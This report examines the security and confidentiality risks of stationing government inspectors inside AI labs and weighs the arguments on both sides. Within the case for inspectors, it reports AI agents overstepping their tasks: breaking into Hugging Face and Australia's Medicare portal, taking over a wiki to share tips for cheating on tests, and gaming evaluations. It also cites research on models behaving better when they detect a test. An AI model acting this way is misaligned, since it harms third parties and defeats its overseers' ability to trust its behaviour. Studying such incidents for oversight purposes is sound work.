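# Security and confidentiality risks of placing government inspectors inside AI labs

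## What embedded inspectors are and which secrets a lab holds

An embedded inspector is a government employee stationed inside an AI lab for months or years, with standing access to its staff, records or systems. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Supporters want governments to learn about dangerous capabilities, accidents and broken safety promises from someone on site, and to depend less on the company's account. But each inspector also becomes another person who could steal the lab's secrets, let them slip, or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. Security specialists call this insider threat, the risk that a person with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

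### How the role differs from other kinds of testing

Most outside scrutiny of AI models has happened at a distance. The company supplies a model, or an account for using it, and the tester probes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's safety, so the company's claims largely determine what gets tested. Some testers get white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, such as its weights and activations. Even these testers learn little about what staff argued over or which warnings managers set aside.

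A one-off visitor can read files and question people, but usually comes to answer a question fixed in advance and then leaves. An investigation of a single incident has the same limit, as when two outside evaluators looked into how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

An outside evaluator is a private or non-profit tester with access to a lab's models or premises. Some have had desks inside labs since October 2026 and are easily mistaken for inspectors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff directly. A government inspector might do all of that too, but the two differ in who employs them and on what terms they stay. The lab chooses evaluators and has them there under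 contract. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) pointed out that the lab can also limit their access or dispense with them. An inspector would answer to a public agency, would probably have a legal right to be there, and would report findings to a government that has its own uses for them.

### The model from banking

The idea of embedded inspectors comes from bank supervision. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some examiners work from the bank's own offices year-round. They read internal risk reports, board papers and loan files, meet managers, and check whether the bank's controls work as its managers claim. When they find a weakness, they write it up and require the bank to fix it. They also give the bank a confidential rating. The law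 entitles them to the bank's records. What they write and collect becomes confidential supervisory information (CSI), whose disclosure the regulator controls.

Anthropic has used this comparison to explain its own programme. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's argument that regulators put examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic conceded that the parallel is imperfect. One flaw is that its evaluators have no public authority behind them, and another is the programme's smaller scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasted Anthropic's six evaluators with the banks' teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of settled procedure. He expects six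 people with an employee's volume of documents to spend most of their time keeping up. He implies that more people are needed, which in a government programme would mean more insiders.

### What a lab must protect

Many of a lab's secrets are trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An inspector could be exposed to much of this information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, when OpenAI admitted assessors in November 2026, it offered them access to source code, saved copies of models in training, training data, monitoring systems, internal documentation and its engineers, as their tasks required.

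Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Foreign states have the most to gain, since they can find the computing power, have military and intelligence uses for the model and need not fear American courts. A rival company gains less, because selling a service built on a stolen model invites discovery and a lawsuit. RAND, an American research organisation, grades a lab's defences on a five-step scale according to how strong an attacker they could stop. A Senate bill of 29 September, described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet personnel, limit insider threats and protect weights from theft or tampering.

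Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. A rival lab is the most likely to benefit from them, because it already has the chips and researchers to use them, and someone can carry an idea there in memory without taking any files. States that back their own AI companies would benefit in the same way. Anthropic withholds its model architecture, the design of the network, even from the evaluators it hosts, because they may also work for other companies. Clubic adds that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An inspector who might later take a job in the industry raises the same concern.

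Of a lab's secrets, unreleased models with their safeguards removed would be most useful to criminals and terrorists. Labs keep these versions because testers cannot measure how much information about hacking or pathogens a model can provide while safeguards block its answers. A thief with a working login could use one without copying its weights, until someone noticed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers had stolen a less dangerous credential, an access key for models already public, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

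Security plans cover who holds which keys, what the monitoring system is set up to detect, and which weaknesses the lab has found but not yet fixed. They have little resale value by themselves but are useful to someone who wants one of the lab's other assets, which makes them a natural target for an intelligence service planning a longer operation. They also complicate inspection, because an official has to see them to judge whether a lab is secure.

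User data includes private conversations and the code and documents that corporate customers give the models. Blackmailers and foreign spies could use it. So could the inspector's own government, whose police and security agencies might otherwise need a warrant to get it. A nonprofit evaluator does not pose this danger in the same form. Anthropic keeps customer data away from METR's team.

Business plans include release dates, chip purchases, financing and legal strategy. Competitors and stock traders would benefit from seeing them, and so would a government in a dispute with the company. The Defense Department, for example, has been fighting Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and California sued OpenAI in November. Anthropic also withholds legally privileged papers from METR.

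A lab cannot simply withhold these secrets from an inspector. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky a model is. Details of how a lab trained a model may explain why the model deceives its users, and may also be what a competitor most wants to know.

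### Where things stand in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no government has permanent inspectors inside an AI lab. None of the American bills and agreements that drew news coverage between October and early December would put them there. The absence of inspectors is more certain for the United States, where such measures attract close attention, than for China or other countries that disclose less. Current arrangements combine government testing, voluntary promises and privately employed evaluators.

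A small centre in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the testing. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the new agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the companies supply versions with reduced or disabled safeguards. Government staff therefore already handle one of the most sensitive items on the list above, but they do so as model testers with no permanent place inside the company.

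By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press found that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee costs roughly $300,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover about 33 people for all its work. Putting resident teams in half a dozen labs would require a larger budget or a different agency.

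Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, leaves this arrangement voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

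The push to put outsiders inside the labs came from the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, which suggests any future federal inspectors might have close ties to the intelligence agencies.

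On 15 October, Anthropic acted on its pledge by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessors. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. The team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

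OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI with scoped access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material from them on security or intellectual-property grounds but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unflattering, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. Transluce has six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

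Critics quoted by Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that Altman has fallen well short of his promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pledge has not been met. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and they must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee it has not approved. These restrictions protect secrets but remove some of the advantages of being inside the company, and a government inspector bound by the same terms would lose those advantages too.

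The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the bodies discussed here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may include source code. It can fine a company that refuses. Neither article gives officials a permanent presence on the developer's premises.

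The leading proposals in Congress would not place resident staff in labs either. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, with whatever access they need to assess risks (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and must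 report an imminent risk of the kinds it lists within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the coming effort on AI as unclear. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) also calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, with a Republican still in the White House.

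Views on whether governments should go further and place their own staff inside labs fall into roughly four camps. One would keep government staff out because every additional insider gives a hostile state another route to the weights and know-how. A second thinks inspectors are worth that risk because governments can't rely on a lab's employees or the evaluators it invites to tell them what they need to know. A third favours managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that let them check a fact while the lab protects unrelated secrets. The fourth worries more about secrecy rules, which could keep the public from learning of a hazard that both the government and the lab know about.

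## The case for keeping government staff out

The people closest to this view spent 2026 arguing against a different measure, government review of AI models before release. Their objections only partly apply to embedded inspectors, who may lack the power to delay a release but see far more of the company than release reviewers do. Opponents of embedding mainly worry that a foreign state might get a lab's secrets through an inspector, or that the inspector's own government might misuse those secrets.

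### The risk of theft

The theft argument here is a reconstruction that starts from the work of security writers. The critics of government review discussed below do not rely on it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely running sophisticated operations against American labs, which he says still behave like ordinary tech companies. A spy service can try to recruit, blackmail or hack people who work inside a lab, and it needs to succeed with only one of them, so each inspector gives it another person to target.

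Suppose 200 people at a lab can reach its most sensitive material, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of falling under a foreign service's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%. Adding ten inspectors with the same odds would raise it to about 19%. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that inspectors add little risk at a large lab if they are no more dangerous than other insiders. The theft argument is much stronger if an inspector is more dangerous than the average employee, and there are two reasons to think so.

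One risk is that inspectors may need unusually broad access. Labs divide their secrets into compartments, so that an engineer who trains models, for example, does not see the security team's list of unfixed weaknesses. An inspector may need to see both the training work and that list, and a spy who controlled the inspector could then obtain secrets that the lab deliberately keeps apart.

One agency would probably inspect several competing labs and keep files on all of them. A spy inside the agency might therefore get secrets from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than from just one of them. Hackers have also broken into government agencies before. Even an honest inspector who visits several labs could accidentally reveal one lab's solution through a question asked at another.

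Much of this argument also applies to private auditors, since an auditing firm with several labs as clients also brings in outsiders and collects rivals' secrets. Anyone who would admit auditors but bar officials has to explain why officials are more dangerous. One possible reason is that a lab can choose and dismiss its contractors. Arnold draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the threat of espionage. He wants the country to treat labs as strategic national assets, which would probably mean more government involvement in their security.

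### Distrust of the state

Loesel (2026) describes the second worry in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and uses China as a warning. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel thinks American review could drift the same way, because a government that controls a model's release also controls the developer's revenue and can ask for concessions. One administration might want proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and the next might want to know why the model disagrees with federal policy.

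Events a month later came close to his prediction. A partner company told the government that it had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the resulting export order made Anthropic suspend use of Fable 5 and its more powerful sibling, Mythos 5, by all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic called the workarounds simple and said other public models had similar ones, but it shut off customer access to both models. When the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, which included working with the government on the release of future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The episode shows how quickly officials can win promises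 from a company that cannot sell its product, though it does not prove an abuse, because the government had a security reason for acting.

An inspector with no say over releases could not apply that pressure directly, but would know when the lab planned to launch, how badly it needed the money and which safety problem it had not solved. An administration could use this information to time a demand. This extension of Loesel's argument is also a reconstruction.

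Officials might also favour a competitor. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government's framework covers, and the process may be classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source labs fear that it will entrench the dominant firms' closed models. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that big companies can afford government approval more easily than start-ups can. Requiring only the largest labs to host inspectors would mostly avoid the cost problem, but officials who spent years inside those labs might come to treat their methods as the standard for everyone else.

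The companies are less hostile to government than these critics. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The company has also proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release, provided that regulators do not decide whether a model can be released, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). OpenAI therefore objects to a government veto over releases, a power that inspectors need not have.

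### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Opponents can point to a court's finding that the American government punished an AI lab for its opinions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts the dispute as Anthropic describes it in a court petition. The Defense Department started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, barring contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's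 *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Each designation led to a separate lawsuit. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation for violating Anthropic's First Amendment rights. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

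On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court rejected the retaliation claim and held that the statute depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the administration opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that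 the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Judge Lin's finding is good evidence that the government was willing to punish Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from inspectors, because the Pentagon had none at Anthropic and did not need any to learn about the company's restrictions. Anthropic stated them openly, and the appeals court relied on the company's own description. Inspectors might have made things worse for Anthropic, since emails and training notes could have supplied the evidence of a sabotage risk that Judge Lin found missing, or a pretext for claiming one. They might also have helped, because an official who had watched Anthropic train Claude could have testified that nobody was tampering with it.

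The dispute also adds to the fear that officials would take a lab's technology for military or intelligence use. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's last two limits and tried to get it through contract terms. Officials who took a copy of the weights would not need the company's consent. This step in the argument is again a reconstruction, and there is no public evidence that officials have tried to take weights.

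### White House influence over the government's testers

Placing inspectors in a technical agency may not keep them at a distance from politics, though supporters of inspection might argue that it would. The closest existing example of such an agency is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former officials with knowledge of the conversations, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

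CNA's October report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the story some support. It cites an account in The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

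A lab could not count on a fair technical finding to protect it. The White House had already intervened in the centre's work. In April it forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. From the account in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre's own tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision that month to block Anthropic's models.

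No statute sets out the centre's role, which makes it easier for the White House to change its leadership, publications and reporting lines. An inspectorate set up the same way would have the same weakness. Informal reporting should especially worry labs, because it may leave no record of what a political aide has learned. But AP did not report that anyone had passed a company's secrets to the White House or used a finding against a company. Some of the critics it describes fear instead that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

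Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties organisation, told AP that the administration is turning model safety into a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. He pointed to the leadership of the new Super Intelligence Force, which includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael's department blacklisted Anthropic. Toh does not side with those who want government out, though, because he also objects to letting labs police their own models.

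Legal limits on what officials may do could reduce some of this distrust without keeping them out of the labs. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and congressional overrides whenever the government tries to restrict a model. Similar rules for inspection findings would make it harder for officials to use the findings as punishment, but would not reduce the risk of foreign espionage.

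### What opponents would do instead

Lyons would leave most of the work to the companies, relying on in-house testing, concern for reputation and the threat of lawsuits. He cites Anthropic's decision in April to hold back an earlier version of Mythos after its own tests showed how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, takes the same decision as a warning that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. Lyons wrote in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. That break-in began during the company's testing.

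Loesel would keep the government's voluntary testing, which needs no new law. Labs would share models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release, and officials could test them through an interface without entering the lab.

The most developed alternative comes from Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. California, New York and Illinois already require labs to publish safety frameworks, and Ball would make that a national rule. Government-licensed private auditors would check whether labs follow their frameworks and how they use AI to build better AI. Certification could be compulsory, or it could earn a lab protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts. Ball argues that private bodies can pay experts more than the civil service does, get computing power faster and win more trust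 abroad. Security agencies would still test models and help labs defend against foreign hackers, but he considers them "ill-suited" to regulating. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, follows a similar plan. According to Transformer, it would require labs to have a licensed auditor but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The main objection to all these proposals is that they depend on what the company chooses to show. For example, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations with assessors embedded at OpenAI seem able to talk to employees, the people who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Financial ties between evaluators and companies are another difficulty.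 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such outside business ties.

Ball concedes that his auditors would at first check labs against rules the labs had written. He replies that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones and that the rules would improve with experience. His reply addresses who sets the standard but not who controls the evidence. Congress could settle that by giving licensed auditors the right to interview any employee and read any relevant file, and by penalizing companies that refused. Opponents of government inspectors could then answer much of the other side's reply without placing officials in labs, though the auditors would also be outsiders whom a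 foreign spy could target.

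## The case that inspectors are worth the risk

Supporters of embedded inspectors accept that each one could leak or steal secrets, but think governments lose more by staying outside. AI systems now cause serious accidents inside labs before release. Companies have reasons to be slow in reporting these accidents, and outsiders who test a finished model cannot see how the company handled them. Supporters conclude that governments need someone independent inside the lab. Most of the writers who make these points want deeper access for outsiders in general, and some would prefer private auditors, so supporters must argue separately that the inspector should be a government official.

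### Accidents before release

A lab usually works with a new model for months before customers see it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that these internal models can be well ahead of anything on sale, and that a company may withhold a model that speeds up its own research. Officials may not know such a model exists.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and was testing with reduced safeguards. A government check before release doesn't cover models that nobody plans to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want audits to cover how companies use their models internally and how they make safety decisions.

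METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and also used some deception. The number of unrecorded cases is unknown.

### The Medicare breach

The clearest example of late reporting involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account. The model had trouble finding them, and on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) it worked out how to run commands on the server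 behind Medicare's statistics portal, where it read internal files and wrote some of its own.

The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. It reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and by 12 August its security team had written up what the model did to the portal. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on messages released to parliament, nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal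 offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

The email also seems to have understated the breach. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that let a user into a system). But in its public statement, which IT-Online reproduces, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

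Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised the delay. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to learn more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter to settle with technical people.

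If Kwon is right, nobody at OpenAI set out to hide anything, but the Australians still waited a month. The argument for inspectors does not depend on companies acting in bad faith. A company that has just found such a breach risks lawsuits and bad headlines by reporting it, so waiting for more facts will often seem prudent. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

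OpenAI was also slow to discuss its agents' takeover of a long-dormant German wiki, which they used to swap tips for cheating on tests. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew weeks before the story came out. The company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders can sometimes discover what a lab has kept quiet, but these researchers had a public record to work from. Outsiders had no comparable record of the Medicare portal breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

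OpenAI has moved faster on other occasions. It says in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it started working with Hugging Face immediately and made the July attack public the next day.

### What an inspector would have changed

An inspector would almost certainly not have stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's own staff missed it, and the review that found it covered billions of training and evaluation runs, far more than any team of officials could read. Automated monitoring is much better suited to this job. OpenAI had no resident inspector, but according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, by October it had alarms that went off when a model in training used the internet in ways it should not, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

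An inspector might have pushed for those alarms earlier. OpenAI says it had seen, before the Hugging Face attack, early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. An official with no stake in the training schedule might have taken those signs more seriously than the company did, though there is no way to show this.

An inspector would have had the best opportunity to help between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI had a written record of the breach and the Australians knew nothing about it. An official who regularly read incident reports would have had a good chance of seeing the record and could have asked when the company planned to tell the Australians. The official might also have caught the point about credentials by comparing the draft email with the logs. But the inspector would have needed access to incident files and permission to warn a foreign government, and an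 American official would answer to Washington first. The report might also have seemed unimportant among many others, since OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and Services Australia at first rated this one low in impact.

After 10 September most of the delay was on the Australian side, and an inspector in San Francisco could not have made Services Australia check its inbox. But a government official might have known to call the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, which heard about the breach only on 15 September. OpenAI also had access to senior people. Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

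Australia has chosen a legal duty to report as its main remedy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a government review recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. Albanese went further in November, saying the law would require it. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. The announced plans do not include stationing officials inside labs.

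A reporting deadline would probably have shortened the August delay without bringing new people into the lab. It would have helped less with the wiki, because a company must first decide that an event is serious enough to report, and OpenAI had decided that this one was nothing new. An inspector who can read the incident log can challenge that decision. Inspectors may therefore be most useful for checking whether companies obey a reporting law, but that law would have to be passed first.

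### What tests of outputs miss

Governments could try to avoid these risks by testing models from outside the lab with black-box access, which lets testers send a model inputs and study its outputs but see nothing else. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why this falls short. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers mostly find the kinds of failure they think to look for. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

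White-box access gives testers better methods. They can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether a dangerous ability remains despite its safety training. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to conservative and liberal users. A black-box tester can only collect answers that seem free of pandering, but a tester with white-box access can look for signs that the model represents the user's politics internally. Finding none would be much better evidence that it will not pander.

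Output-only testing has become less reliable since then because some models recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a May memorandum, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned being tested, a tester who saw only its outputs could easily have trusted it too much.

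Reading a model's reasoning does not fully solve this. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote. Apollo tests models for the labs and would benefit from the access it requests. However, it ran the o3 project with OpenAI, and Anthropic produced the Mythos figures itself.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how a system behaves in practice. This reason is hard to defend for a model that changes its behaviour when it detects signs of a test. The paper also argues that weaker access carries fewer risks, which still counts against placing inspectors inside labs.

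However, better tests of a model do not require a resident official. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run many white-box methods remotely, through an interface that does not release the weights, or work in a secure room at the lab. Apollo also proposes isolated environments, and asks for access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations and versions with fewer safeguards. None of this access would have revealed the Medicare breach to Australia, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and its security team's report.

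An inspector's presence matters more for what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, or information about how a company built, tested and used a model. This includes internal test results and the reasons for design choices, which can show whether staff knew about a problem and what they did about it. A visiting auditor can request these records only after learning that they exist, while a resident inspector can hear about a problem when staff are still arguing over it.

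### Why the insider should be an official

Brundage and colleagues would give this work to private auditors, with access to governance records and staff interviews. They worry that governments may lack the technical expertise and agility to do it alone.

Supporters of official inspectors can reply that a company should not choose the people who check it, and that a government can warn other governments directly. AI Frontiers argues that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against hostile states, and RAND thinks that the highest levels of security need government help in any case. But Congress could give private auditors some of the same legal powers, and an intelligence agency can brief a lab without placing staff there. Using officials instead of private auditors has a real advantage, but a smaller one than having any independent inspector inside the lab.

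Officials could also miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale, and only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider neither of the top two levels feasible yet. Making the auditors government employees would not solve that problem, so a lab determined to mislead its inspectors could probably do so for a while.

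### One more insider among many

Labs already give access to many people who could betray them, including contractors, new staff and the engineers at cloud companies who maintain the computers that labs rent. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, the hackers they hire to look for weaknesses. If a lab accepts all these people, a few officials who have passed background checks may add little risk.

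Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to a competitor, because labs constantly try to recruit each other's researchers. But Casper and colleagues are unsure whether labs could bind auditors to secrecy as firmly as employees without outside legal backing. A lab could not fire a government inspector, so a law would need to punish leaks.

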